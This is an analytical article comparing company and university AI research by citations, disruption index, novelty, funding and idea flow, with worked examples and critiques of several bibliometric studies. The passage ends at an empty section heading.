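If Chow and Poon's percentages held for Färber and Tampakis's groups, the most cited tenth would include about 6,770 academic papers, 585 hybrids and 290 papers by companies alone. Academic papers would make up almost 90% of these highly cited papers, even though each was half as likely as a company paper to be among them. This example combines two different samples, but any plausible numbers would give a similar result.

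Universities' majority is less secure at the leading conferences, where companies publish a larger share of the papers. At the five conferences that Färber and Tampakis examined, academic papers outnumbered those with a company author by only about four to one. Internet Health Report's *Author affiliations in highly cited papers over 10 years* (2022) found that corporate affiliations in the 100 most-cited papers at two major conferences increased significantly between 2008 and 2019. This does not contradict CSET, which covered machine learning more widely and sorted whole papers. The Internet Health Report looked at authors' affiliations instead, so a joint paper adds to its corporate figure.

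Companies dominate if one counts leading models instead of papers. Liang and colleagues examined 173 notable language and vision models and found that company teams produced 25 in 2022, while academic teams produced two. Their data come from researchers at Epoch AI and are biased toward expensive systems, much like Epoch AI's later list.

### How the disruption index works

A paper can attract citations because it adds to an existing line of research or because it replaces one. The disruption index tries to tell these apart by checking whether later authors who cite a paper also cite the older work it drew on. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised it for patents, and Wu, Wang and Evans applied it to scientific papers in 2019. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, give the usual formula:

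*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*)

- *Nᵢ* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *Nⱼ* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *Nₖ* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

Suppose 60 later papers cite a new paper on translation but none of its references, 20 cite both the paper and some of its references, and 120 cite only the references. The new paper's score is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 120) = 0.2. If all 80 papers that cite it had also cited its references, it would score −80/200 = −0.4 with the same number of citations. Scores run from −1, for a paper that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that completely replaces it.

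An important paper can have a negative score. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) gives the example of a 1995 paper with strong experimental evidence for Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter physicists had long predicted. The work won a Nobel Prize, but it made the older theory more important. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) argues that the index mainly captures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. The index can show that one training method has replaced another, but not how much either mattered.

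### What can distort the score

One extra reference can change the score considerably. If the translation paper also cites a standard training method that everyone uses, 30 of its 60 "disruptive" citations may come from papers that also cite the method. Another 1,000 papers may cite the method but not the translation paper. The score then becomes (30 − 50)/(30 + 50 + 1,120), or about −0.02, although the paper's ideas are the same. Zhou and colleagues found that scores tend to fall as reference lists grow longer. This matters in deep learning, where many papers cite the same few tools and data sets.

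The score also depends on when it is measured. In a sample of nearly 6 million papers from all fields, Zhou's team found that more than 60% scored higher ten years after publication than after five.

Missing data can distort the index more. If a database has no references for a paper, no later paper can appear to cite them, so *Nⱼ* and *Nₖ* are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has any citations. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) shows that most such papers do have references that the database failed to record. The error is common. *Dimensions* (2023), which calculated the index for the research database of that name, found 13 million publications without references.

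Zhou and colleagues tested whether the disruption index can pick out prize-winning work from 10.7 million papers. A paper associated with the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had a higher disruption score than a randomly chosen paper 63% of the time and more citations 83% of the time. Across five kinds of honour, the index averaged 47%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, while citations averaged 95%. This is a poor result for a measure meant to find breakthroughs, although the test probably makes citation counts look better than they are, because prize committees may favour famous papers and not every prize-winning paper is disruptive.

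### Opposite results for company papers

Liang and colleagues found that company papers scored 42% higher on average for disruption than academic papers. Chow and Poon found the reverse. In their data, an academic paper had a 10.3% chance of being in the top tenth of its year for disruption, compared with 7.8% for a company or hybrid paper.

| | Liang and colleagues | Chow and Poon |
|---|---|---|
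| Database | Microsoft Academic Graph, late 2021 | OpenAlex, May 2026 |
| Papers | AI conferences, 1995–2020 | AI articles and preprints, 2010–2021 |
| Citation window for disruption | Not stated | Five years |
| Comparison | Average score | Chance of a top-tenth score |
| Adjusted for other differences | No | Yes, though the article does not list them |
| More disruptive group | Companies | Universities |

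These results can both be correct, because a few very high scores can raise a group's average without putting many of its papers in the top tenth. Suppose that two of 100 company papers score 0.5, ten of 100 academic papers score 0.08, and the rest in both groups score zero. The company average is 25% higher (0.010 against 0.008). But if a paper needs 0.05 to reach the top tenth, ten academic papers qualify and only two company papers do.

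Liang's list of the most disruptive papers fits this explanation. The top ten include the transformer paper, PageRank (the method behind Google's search engine), Adam (a standard way to train neural networks) and PyTorch (widely used software for building them). A few papers like these can give a company or hybrid group a high average even when most of its papers are not disruptive.

However, the papers on the list are suspiciously well known. Under the usual formula, an obscure paper with three citations gets a perfect score if those three papers cite none of its references and no other paper cites those references either. Among the roughly 200,000 papers that Liang's team studied, there should be many such papers at the top of the ranking. Lau and Lau, in *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, found papers with few citations and very high disruption scores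 among 16,202 conference papers from 2020 to 2024. They think these papers may influence the field before researchers recognise them, but with so few citations a high score could also be due to chance.

Liang's team may therefore have left out little-cited papers or used a version of the index that gives extra weight to highly cited ones, although the team mentions neither. Leibel and Bornmann describe such a weighted version. If Liang's team used it, companies' papers would score higher on disruption partly because they are cited more.

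A more certain weakness is that Liang's team did not adjust their disruption results for field, team size or the authors' records, although they made these adjustments for citations and novelty. They also found that disruption scores rose sharply after 2010, when companies were publishing more. If they averaged all the years together, company papers would look more disruptive simply for being more recent. Chow and Poon avoided this problem by ranking papers within each year.

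Chow and Poon's broader sample could have favoured universities instead. It includes many papers outside the leading conferences, and a paper in a little-studied specialty may cite work that few other papers cite, which keeps *Nₖ* small and makes a high score easier to reach. Missing references would also favour universities if they were more common in papers from minor journals, where companies publish less.

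The choice of database seems less important, because OpenAlex took over much of Microsoft's data. The different citation windows could matter, but it is hard to say which group they would favour.

Researchers have reached opposite results with this index before. According to Leibel and Bornmann, Wu and colleagues found in 2019 that small teams produce more disruptive papers, while Petersen and colleagues found in 2025 that large teams do. The two studies used different databases, citation windows and controls. When Leibel and Bornmann ran the analysis across many reasonable combinations of these choices, small teams' papers were more disruptive, but the difference was so small that it may not matter in practice. Nobody seems to have run this kind of analysis to compare companies with universities.

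Some further evidence supports Chow and Poon's result. According to the literature survey *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers and 1.7 million papers found that academics who moved to companies went on to write less disruptive papers. Because the study follows researchers through a change of job, differences between the people companies and universities employ are less likely to explain the result. But a researcher who starts to write about popular deep-learning methods at a company will cite papers that are more popular, which lowers the disruption score even if the work is just as original.

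The typical company paper is probably no more disruptive than the typical academic one, and may be less so. A few company papers may still have changed the field completely, and hardly anyone would deny that the transformer paper did.

### Novelty

Universities have a clearer lead in novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured from a paper's references. For every pair of conferences or journals a paper cites, they compared how often other papers cite the two together with how often this would happen by chance. A paper that cites a machine-learning conference and a hydrology journal is therefore more novel than one that cites two machine-learning conferences.

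Academic papers have been more novel than company papers since about 2010, even after adjustment for field, team size and the authors' records. Among hybrid papers, those with company researchers as first and last authors had more citations and higher disruption scores, while those with academics in both positions had fewer citations and more unusual references.

However, a paper can have an unusual reference list without containing a new idea. The papers with the highest novelty scores included one on a crop recommendation system, one on water forecasting and a guide to software malpractice for tech companies. Each combined subjects that rarely appear together, but the crop system used Inception V3, an image-recognition model Google had already published.

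## Why are papers from firms cited more?

Company papers could attract more citations for one or more of four reasons. Companies may hire people whose work would be cited often anywhere, which is a *selection effect*. They may supply computing power, data and engineers that improve the research. They may release software and models that other researchers use and have to cite. Or readers may pay more attention to a paper because it has Google's name on it.

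Each explanation predicts something different when one thing changes and the rest stays the same.

| Explanation | What to compare | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | One person's papers with a company and with a university | Little or no difference |
| Resources | One person's papers with and without a company's machines, data and engineers | More citations with them, even if readers do not know where the work was done |
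| Tools | Citations to ideas and citations to software or models that the citing authors used | A much smaller company lead once the second kind is left out |
| Famous name | The same paper with and without the company's name | More attention with the name |

Yue's *I, Google* comes closest to the first comparison. It circulated as a draft in October 2023 and became the first chapter of Yue's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Open Science and Open Software in Firm Innovation* (2024). Yue's CV of August 2024 lists the paper as in preparation for the journal *Management Science*.

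### A model of resources and constraints

Yue starts with a model of a researcher who could work at a university or a company. The researcher has several project ideas, each with a scientific value *S* and a commercial value *F*. She picks the idea with the highest *S* if she works at a university and the one with the highest *F* if she works at a company, but the company's resources multiply the scientific value of the finished paper by *R*.

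Suppose she has three ideas with scientific values of 10, 8 and 4, and the second is worth the most to the company. Her university paper would have a scientific value of 10, and her company paper 8*R*. The company paper would be more valuable to science if *R* were 1.5, with a value of 12, but less valuable if *R* were 1.1, with a value of 8.8.

The break-even value of *R* depends on how closely scientific and commercial value go together. Let μ be the average scientific value of her ideas, σ their standard deviation, ρ the correlation between the two kinds of value, and *e* the number of standard deviations by which the best of her ideas should beat the average. Then

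*R*\* = (μ + *e*σ) / (μ + ρ*e*σ)

For five ideas whose values follow a normal curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, *e* is about 1.16. If the correlation between the two kinds of value is 0.5, the company has to improve the work by 19% to make up for the worse choice of project, or by 47% if they are unrelated.

The model predicts that company papers will do better on average if the company has enough resources, and that the lead will grow with those resources. Topics should also shift toward the company's interests. The lead should be largest among the best papers, because the most profitable idea is sometimes also the best science, and then the researcher gets the resources without giving anything up. For example, Hinton's work on distillation continued his academic research on neural networks, and Google had a commercial reason to want smaller models, which could run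 on phones.

### The same researcher on two teams

To test this, Yue searched the Scopus database for people who had published at leading AI conferences and had listed both a company and a university on at least one paper, and found 3,965. For each year in which someone did this, the study includes all their journal and conference papers with up to ten authors. That gives 77,847 observations but only about 62,000 different papers, because a paper by two of these researchers counts twice. The citation results use the 47,411 observations from before 2018, which had five years to collect citations.

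Joelle Pineau, for example, was a professor at McGill University and also led research at Facebook. In 2018 she published with industry colleagues on reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error, and with university colleagues on a smart wheelchair and on cancer treatment in mice. Comparing papers by the same person in the same year removes differences in talent, reputation and general interests. Yue also adjusted for the university and for the co-authors' experience.

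Even without those adjustments, the citation gap is much smaller in this group. Across some 82,000 papers from leading AI conferences, those with mostly company authors averaged 115 citations over five years, and the rest averaged 38. Among papers by the dual-affiliated researchers, the averages were 41 and 24.

The adjusted estimates compare papers written entirely by company authors with papers that have no company authors. The estimates vary with how much weight the method gives to a few very successful papers.

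| Method | Estimated gain in field-weighted citations |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the score | 12.5% |
| Difference in average scores | 27% |
| Ratio of average scores (a Poisson model) | 45% |

Yue summarises this as a gain of 12% to 44%. The lower figure is probably too low for a typical paper. Many papers have no citations, and zero has no logarithm, so the analysis adds one to every score before taking logarithms. The 12.5% is therefore a rise in the score plus one. For a paper with a score near 1, about the median in this sample, that means roughly 26% more citations.

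However, only 5% of the papers in the sample had a company share of 100%, and the average share was 20%. When Yue compared papers with mostly company authors with all others, the logarithmic estimate fell to 6.7%.

The gain was largest among the most-cited papers, as the model predicts. On the logarithmic scale, it was about 7% near the bottom of the citation range and 16% near the top. An all-company paper was 54% more likely to be in the top 5%, but only 11% more likely to be in the top half. Some of this pattern would appear even if company involvement helped every paper equally, because a small shift in a bell curve has its largest proportional effect in the tail. Yue estimates that an equal shift would raise the chance of reaching the top 5% by 22%. Assuming a normal curve, the increase would be about 32%, which still leaves much of the 54% unexplained.

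Company involvement also changed the topics of papers. It made a paper about 7 percentage points more likely to count as computer science, and it made medical papers about half as common and biochemistry papers about a quarter as common. These categories are broad and based on the journal or conference, but a second classification that sorts individual papers gave a similar result.

### How much of the gap does this explain?

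Papers without a company majority average 38 citations. A within-person gain of 12% would add 4.6 citations to that average and a gain of 44% would add 16.7, which is 6% to 22% of the 77-citation gap. This is only a rough illustration, because the percentages refer to field-weighted citations and all-company papers, while the gap is in raw citations and includes any paper with mostly company authors.

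The dual-affiliated researchers' own papers are a better-matched base for these percentages. Applied to 24 citations, the same percentages give 2.9 and 10.6 citations, or 17% to 62% of the 17-citation gap in that group. Working with a company may therefore explain a fair part of the gap among researchers with both affiliations, even though it explains little of the gap between companies and universities as a whole.

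Yue attributes most of the larger gap to selection, which fits Jurowetzki and colleagues' findings on companies recruiting highly cited academics. But the other 78% to 94% is not a measure of selection alone, because full-time employees may have better access to machines and data than a professor who visits for part of the week, and some of them wrote the papers behind very popular tools.

Selection also seems to explain more of the difference in typical citation counts than in the chance of writing a top 1% paper. Among dual-affiliated researchers, comparing only papers by the same person in the same year cut the logarithmic estimate from 17.9% to 10.9%. The estimated effect on the chance of writing a top 1% paper fell much less, from 1.2 percentage points to 1.0.

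### Do researchers take their best ideas to the company?

A professor with one team at a university and another at a company decides which team gets each idea. Suppose her university papers average 24 citations. She gives the company team an idea that would have earned 30 at the university, and the paper earns 36. That is 12 more than her university average, but 6 of the 12 come from her choice of idea and only 6 from the company.

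Yue argues that a researcher would take her better ideas to a company only if its resources improved them further, so the company's contribution must be positive. This is reasonable, but it supports only the direction of the effect, not its size. Half of the gain in the example would still be spurious. A researcher's better work may also go to the company team for other reasons. The company may recruit a professor because of a promising idea she already has, or she may spend more hours on company projects. Comparing papers by the same person does not control for the time she spends on each one.

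As a check, Yue looked at papers written with earlier collaborators, reasoning that researchers are less likely to have chosen an existing team for one particular idea. The estimate was 10.8% when at least one co-author was an earlier collaborator, 8.0% when at least half were and 6.0% when all were, though the last figure could easily be due to chance. The decline may be noise from shrinking samples, but it could also mean that matching ideas to teams explains part of the effect.

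Papers from companies may also be cited more because companies leave weaker work unpublished. Yue thinks this is unlikely to matter, because companies that block a paper usually do so to protect its commercial value, not because the science is poor. But weak results can also go unpublished because nobody writes them up. A PhD student needs publications and will often write up a modest result, while a company engineer may move on to the next project. Miserocchi and colleagues found that academics who moved to top firms published fewer AI papers but became more likely to write a highly cited one. This finding is as consistent with selective publication as it is with better resources.

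One bias instead shrinks the measured difference. If a professor uses something she learned at Facebook in her McGill papers, those papers improve too. Because of the other problems, Yue calls the estimate a "conditional correlation" rather than the effect of working with a company.

The result may also not apply to people who leave universities altogether. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that their work tends to lose impact after they move. The dual-affiliated researchers were mostly senior, with a median first publication in 2002, and some could negotiate the freedom to direct their own research. Ordinary employees may get the same computers but have less control over how they use them.

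### The choice of conference

When Yue compares only papers from the same journal or conference, the average gain shrinks to 5.7% and is no longer statistically significant. Company teams may therefore get more citations partly because they publish in more visible journals and conferences.

The conference where a paper appears can greatly affect how often it is cited. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) covers 4,015 authors who published at both specialist language conferences and general machine-learning ones. It matched each author's machine-learning conference paper with the same author's language-conference paper closest to it in content. The machine-learning conference papers had about 118% more citations. Part of this difference may arise because authors send their stronger work to the larger meetings. Still, one person's papers can differ a lot in citations without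 any change of employer.

It is hard to say whether an analysis should adjust for the conference where a paper appeared. If company resources made the paper good enough for a better conference, adjusting removes part of the benefit the analysis is meant to measure. The adjustment is right if company teams merely prefer conferences with larger audiences. Even after the adjustment, company teams are more likely to write a top 1% paper, so the conference alone does not explain the lead of the most successful company papers.

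### Is the rest due to resources?

Yue had no direct measure of computing power, data or engineering help, so used the number of papers a company published in the same year as a stand-in for its resources. The citation gain was about 19 percentage points larger at a company that published about 126 more papers a year than average (one standard deviation).

A company that publishes 126 more papers is also better known, so the result fits the famous-name explanation just as well. The estimates for individual companies are a little more helpful. Google's was about 30%, but more than 20 companies contributed to the overall gain, including SenseTime, Tencent and Baidu. Siemens and Motorola are also household names, but they did not seem to bring the same benefit. So general fame is probably not enough to explain the gain, though a reputation for AI research might be.

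Company papers' lead tends to grow among the best papers, but this does little to explain why they are cited more. In Yue's model, the scientific value of company papers varies more because the company does not choose projects for their science. The gap between company and university papers would therefore widen toward the top even if the company had no extra resources. The stronger evidence is that company papers do better on average despite the shift toward commercial topics. Something must make up for that constraint, but it could be better resources, better ideas or a better-known name.

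Studies of hardware have not settled why papers from firms are cited more. Hao and colleagues found that citations to papers on large general-purpose models rose only modestly with the number of GPUs, and more clearly with the GPUs' total computing speed. Chen and colleagues found a weak link between hardware and citations in language research. Both findings are correlations, and groups that can afford faster chips can usually also afford better-known researchers.

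If resources explain why company papers are cited more, their lead should vary between sciences. Yue compared 2.24 million papers published between 2008 and 2017 in leading journals and conferences across many fields. Papers written mostly by company researchers were cited more in computer science, medicine and pharmaceuticals, and less in physics, chemistry and earth science. So the gap in AI is large but not unique. These comparisons don't adjust for who wrote the papers, so they could just as easily reflect differences in hiring as differences in equipment.

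### Citing a tool

Some papers are cited because other researchers use what they describe. Developers had built more than 150,000 projects on PyTorch by September 2022, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple all use it, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *The Open Language of AI*. A paper on predicting floods may cite PyTorch only to record which software was used. That citation is good evidence that Meta produced something useful, but very weak evidence that Meta's ideas influenced the study of floods.

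Citations of Google's BERT are harder to interpret. A researcher might cite it because they started from its trained parameters, compared their own model with it, or adopted its training method, in which the model learns by guessing words hidden from a text. Only the last clearly transfers an idea. A researcher who starts from the trained parameters is mainly using the results of Google's computing power. The distinction is not always sharp, since a model's design can also contain ideas. *Who is leading in AI?* found that Google, OpenAI and Meta developed a large share of the algorithmic innovations behind language models.

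A few such releases could account for the whole gap in average citations. In Färber and Tampakis's data, the company papers' lead adds up to roughly 100,000 citations, about as many as seven papers as popular as BERT would receive.

Yue found a gain of 7% near the bottom of the citation range, which tools cannot easily explain because papers there are not being cited for popular software. The study's citation data also end with papers from 2017, a year before BERT, and exclude papers with more than ten authors, as large software projects often have. Citations to tools therefore distort its estimates less than they would a simple average of all company papers.

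Reliance on large models may also move citations away from universities. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that academic work received a smaller share of the citations in papers with high computing demands than in papers with low demands. Researchers who adapt a company's model have to cite the company, but they may also work on subjects where companies publish more.

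Färber and Tampakis, Liang and colleagues, and Yue all count a citation to a tool the same as a citation to an idea. Separating the two would require examining the sentence in which each citation appears, which language models now make practical for large collections of papers. Until someone does this, the share of companies' citation lead that comes from tools will remain unknown. Tools probably explain much of the lead in average citations but little of the lead for the typical paper.

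### A famous name

The best experiment on company names tested their effect on reviewers, not readers. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided the reviewers of a conference on web search and data mining into two groups. Only one group could see the authors' names and employers. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group.

Reviewers who could see that a paper came from a top company had 2.10 times the odds of giving it a positive review. The odds ratio was 1.58 for top universities and 1.63 for famous authors. If a paper had a 30% chance of a positive review from a reviewer who did not know its origin, a top company's name would raise that chance to about 47%, and a top university's name would raise it to about 40%.

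The two groups did not review under quite the same conditions. Reviewers could request papers, and those who saw the names requested fewer and favoured top institutions. Some may have liked company papers more because they had chosen subjects they knew well. Tomkins and colleagues also describe an experiment that avoids this problem, in which an orthopaedics journal sent reviewers the same invented manuscript, supposedly by two past presidents of the profession's American academy. Reviewers who saw the names rated it more highly.

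If reviewers let in weaker papers because Google wrote them, Google's accepted papers should be worse on average, which would reduce its citation lead. Favourable reviews therefore do not directly explain why published company papers are cited more. The experiment matters mainly because readers may have the same bias as reviewers. Blind review does not prevent this bias among readers, who can see who wrote a paper once it is published, and often earlier on a preprint.

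*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that papers with industry ties had about twice the Altmetric impact, a measure of online attention, of independent work. They also had more academic citations. Those papers are about social media rather than AI. Online attention is also a weak test of whether a company's name makes the difference, because famous companies tend to work on popular subjects, and their data or press offices could also be responsible.

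There does not seem to be a clean test of how a company's name affects citations to AI papers, but one could be modelled on a study from medical research. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues tracked citations to papers that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The scientists' new status could not have improved papers that were already finished. Yue puts the resulting increase in citations at about 30%, which is within the range of the company effect, although Azoulay's team described it as small and short-lived. The equivalent test in AI would follow papers that academics wrote before joining Google or OpenAI, and check whether citations to them rose faster after the move than citations to similar papers by academics who stayed.

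## Who cites whom, and which way do ideas travel?

A company paper's 100 citations could all come from universities or all from other companies. If they all came from companies, they would be no evidence that the paper's ideas had spread beyond industry. Researchers usually trace the exchange of ideas between companies and universities by checking who cites whom, but ideas also move when people change jobs, companies buy inventions, or the two sides work together.

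### Sorting papers by who paid for them

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) sorts papers by who funded them, whereas most studies of this exchange sort them by the authors' employers. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, two each in general AI, computer vision, machine learning, language processing and web search. The researchers used the Scopus database to identify the funders thanked in each paper's acknowledgements. One person reviewed the 4,206 funders with at least ten papers and marked as industry any that were neither public nor nonprofit. Software then searched the names of the remaining funders for known companies.

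About 10% of the papers acknowledged company funding, 51% had public or nonprofit funding, and 40% had no recorded funder. The industry-funded share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

Google employees who write a paper at work usually have no grant to acknowledge, so their paper would fall in the unfunded group even though Google paid for the work. The industry-funded group probably consists largely of university papers with company grants, so results about it may not apply to papers that companies write themselves.

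The sample also omits NeurIPS, one of the most important machine-learning conferences and the one where Google's transformer paper appeared. Gnewuch and colleagues could not match NeurIPS in their copy of Scopus, so they used ICML instead. The period covered is also unclear, because the abstract gives it as 1998–2022 but a table labels the same 49,811 papers as the last five years' output.

### The Citation Preference Ratio

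Publicly funded papers receive more citations in total than industry-funded ones simply because there are five times as many of them. To allow for this, Gnewuch and colleagues devised the *Citation Preference Ratio* (CPR), which compares the citations a group receives with the number it would receive if citations followed its share of papers:

CPR = *C_f* / (*C* × *N_f* / *N*)

Here *C_f* is the number of citations to the group, *C* is the number of citations to all groups, *N_f* is the number of papers in the group and *N* is the total number of papers. A ratio of 1 means that the group's share of citations equals its share of papers.

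Suppose there are 1,000 papers, of which 100 are industry-funded, 500 publicly funded and 400 unfunded, and that AI papers cite them 20,000 times. The industry-funded papers are 10% of the total, so their expected number of citations is 2,000. If they receive 3,000, their CPR is 3,000/2,000 = 1.5. If the unfunded papers receive 6,000 against an expected 8,000, their CPR is 0.75. The remaining 11,000 citations give the publicly funded papers a CPR of 1.1.

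In the real data, the CPR of industry-funded papers rose from 2019 and passed 1 in 2021. But unfunded papers had a higher ratio than industry-funded ones until 2022, which is odd because the average unfunded paper at these conferences has about a sixth as many citations. The ratio may include older cited work from outside the ten conferences, much of it classic research with no funding record in Scopus.

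The age of the papers could also explain some of the rise. The CPR counts a paper from last month and a paper from five years ago as equally available to cite. Industry-funded papers multiplied between 2016 and 2020, and many would at first have been too new to have collected citations. Their CPR would then rise as they aged, even if nobody's preferences changed.

### An exaggerated citation lead

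The median citation count of industry-funded papers is about twice that of publicly funded papers and more than eight times that of unfunded ones.

| | Industry-funded | Public or nonprofit funding | No recorded funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| h-index | 570 | 893 | 380 |
| h-index divided by papers | 12% | 4% | 2% |
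| Average age of cited work | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |

The means may be unreliable, because multiplying them by the numbers of papers gives 6.7 million citations, nearly three times the 2.3 million that Gnewuch and colleagues say they analysed.

They also report that 12% of industry-funded papers have a high citation impact, compared with 4% of publicly funded and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, and that ratio tends to fall as a group grows. For example, ten papers with 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation have an h-index of 5, so their ratio is 50%. A hundred papers, ten at each of those citation counts, are just as well cited, but their h-index is 10, so their ratio is only 10%.

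The publicly funded group is more than five times the size of the industry-funded one, which badly skews the comparison. The h-index of similarly cited groups often grows with the square root of their size. By that rough correction, a group of 25,190 papers as well cited as the industry-funded ones would have an h-index of about 1,300, compared with 893 for the publicly funded papers. The industry-funded papers would then lead by nearly 50%, far less than the threefold lead that 12% against 4% suggests.

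The claim that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variance in citation counts is mistaken. The correlation is 0.133, and the share of variance is its square, about 1.8%. Gnewuch and colleagues also attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which compares how much values vary within each group and does not produce a correlation. Whichever test produced the correlation, funding type is a very weak predictor of how many citations a paper will get.

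### Do industry-funded papers keep to themselves?

Gnewuch and colleagues measured insularity as the share of industry-funded papers' references that go to other industry-funded work, minus the average share across all three groups. The difference is about 2 percentage points. Because that average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, their gap from the other two groups is larger, at about 3 points. For example, if 15% of industry-funded papers' references go to industry-funded work, and the share is 12% for each of the other groups, the average is 13% and the score is 2.

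The 15% in this example is the real figure for 2022, so around 85% of the references in industry-funded papers went to other work.

Publicly funded and unfunded papers favour their own kind by more percentage points than industry-funded papers do, which makes the phrase "Greater Insularity" in the paper's full title hard to defend. Percentage points arguably understate a small group's preference, since 2 points above an average of 13% is an excess of 15%, while 5 points above an average of 50% is an excess of only 10%. Even in relative terms, though, industry-funded papers favour their own kind only mildly.

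Industry-funded papers also do not seem to be increasing their citations of industry-funded work faster than the rest of the field. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references to such work grew by 41% in industry-funded papers, 39% in unfunded papers and 44% in publicly funded ones.

Sorting papers by employer gives a different result. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, which covers language processing, reports that company papers favour their own side more than academic papers do, in line with the "industry bubble" that Liang and colleagues described. Both results can be right, because a professor with a Google grant still works among academics and reads what they read, while a Google employee may hear about a colleague's method long before it is published and build on it because the code is already available.

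### A difference of three months

The third claim in the title of Gnewuch and colleagues' paper is a "recency bias", which they measured by averaging the age of the works that each paper cites. For example, a 2022 paper that cites one work from 2010 and one from 2020 has an average of 7 years. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the average was 4.79 years for industry-funded papers, 4.92 for publicly funded papers and 5.03 for unfunded papers, though an appendix gives the last figure as 5.08.

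The gap is about three months between industry-funded and unfunded papers, and about seven weeks between industry-funded and publicly funded papers. With this many papers, chance is unlikely to explain the gaps, but differences in subject easily could. Language processing and computer vision accounted for 58% of the industry-funded papers, and deep learning quickly made much of the older work in both areas obsolete. Unfunded and publicly funded papers cite more work from slower-moving fields such as mathematics. Gnewuch and colleagues did not compare papers on the same subject, so company money may have nothing to do with the gaps.

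### Which phrases catch on

A citation does not show whether the citing authors took up an idea. Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, tried to trace ideas more directly by tracking phrases from a paper's abstract that reappear in the abstracts of later papers citing it. They used about 166,000 AI papers and a list of 17 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Tencent.

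The main measure is the *sticking factor*: of the papers that cite at least one earlier paper with a given phrase in its abstract, the share that use the phrase themselves. Suppose 200 papers cite a technology company's papers with "few-shot learning" in the abstract, and 30 of them use the phrase. The company's sticking factor for that phrase is 15%. If 500 papers cite academic papers with the phrase in the abstract and 50 use it, the figure for academia is 10%.

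Across all phrases, Giziński and colleagues found no significant difference in how often those used in papers from universities, large technology companies and companies in general caught on. But when they compared different institutions' use of the same phrase, it caught on more often after appearing in a technology company's paper. They concluded that the claim that Big Tech dominates is oversimplified.

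Company papers' apparent advantage over academic papers that use the same phrase may be partly an artifact of the method. Almost 98% of the papers in the sample had no author from a large technology company. A researcher who cites one of the rare company papers on few-shot learning has probably read widely on the subject and cited several academic papers as well. They would probably use the phrase even without the company paper, but the method still credits that paper.

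### Distillation, from Cornell to Google and back

The history of one idea shows how citations can hide its origin. In 2006, Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, then at Cornell University, published a method they called model compression. The most accurate systems of the time were often *ensembles*, which combine the predictions of hundreds or thousands of separate models. These were too slow and large for many uses, such as the paper's examples of Google, hand-held computers and hearing aids. The method trained one small model to imitate the ensemble.

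Caruana, one of the idea's inventors, later took it with him to Microsoft Research. He returned to it in 2014 with Lei Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, they trained shallow neural networks to imitate deep ones and got similar accuracy on speech and image tests.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method a more general form at Google, along with the name "distillation". They credited the Cornell group with having pioneered a version of it. The heart of their method is what a large "teacher" model can tell a small "student" about wrong answers. A photograph of a dog looks more like a cat than a car, but an ordinary label says only "dog". A trained model gives every possible answer a score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

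*qᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is the *temperature*, normally 1. If the scores are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and −1 for car, the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Raising the temperature to 4 changes them to 55%, 33% and 12%. The order stays the same, but the student gets a much stronger signal about which mistakes are reasonable. The student trains on these softer probabilities at the same high temperature, then is used at a temperature of 1.

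The Cornell group trained the student to match the teacher's raw scores. Hinton and colleagues showed that this is a special case of their own method at very high temperatures.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors. They then tried a speech model much like the one behind voice search on Android phones. Averaging the predictions of ten copies raised the accuracy of its basic sound classification from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single distilled model reached 60.8%. Google could get most of the benefit of ten models while running only one. A university had largely invented the method, but Google had the voice-search model and a strong reason to shrink it.

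Academics quickly adopted the new version. By October 2015, seven months after the preprint, the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) used Google's term for a family of methods that included Cornell's. In January 2025, a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, applied distillation to models that reason step by step. It trained one for less than $450, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* (2025).

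That article traces the idea to the Google paper and does not mention Cornell. Researchers who cite only the 2015 paper, which had passed 25,000 citations by then, probably do the same. Each academic citation of it appears to show an idea moving from a company to a university, although part of the idea came from a university nine years earlier. The label "company" is also questionable, because a footnote in the paper gives Hinton a second affiliation at the University of Toronto.

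### People and patents

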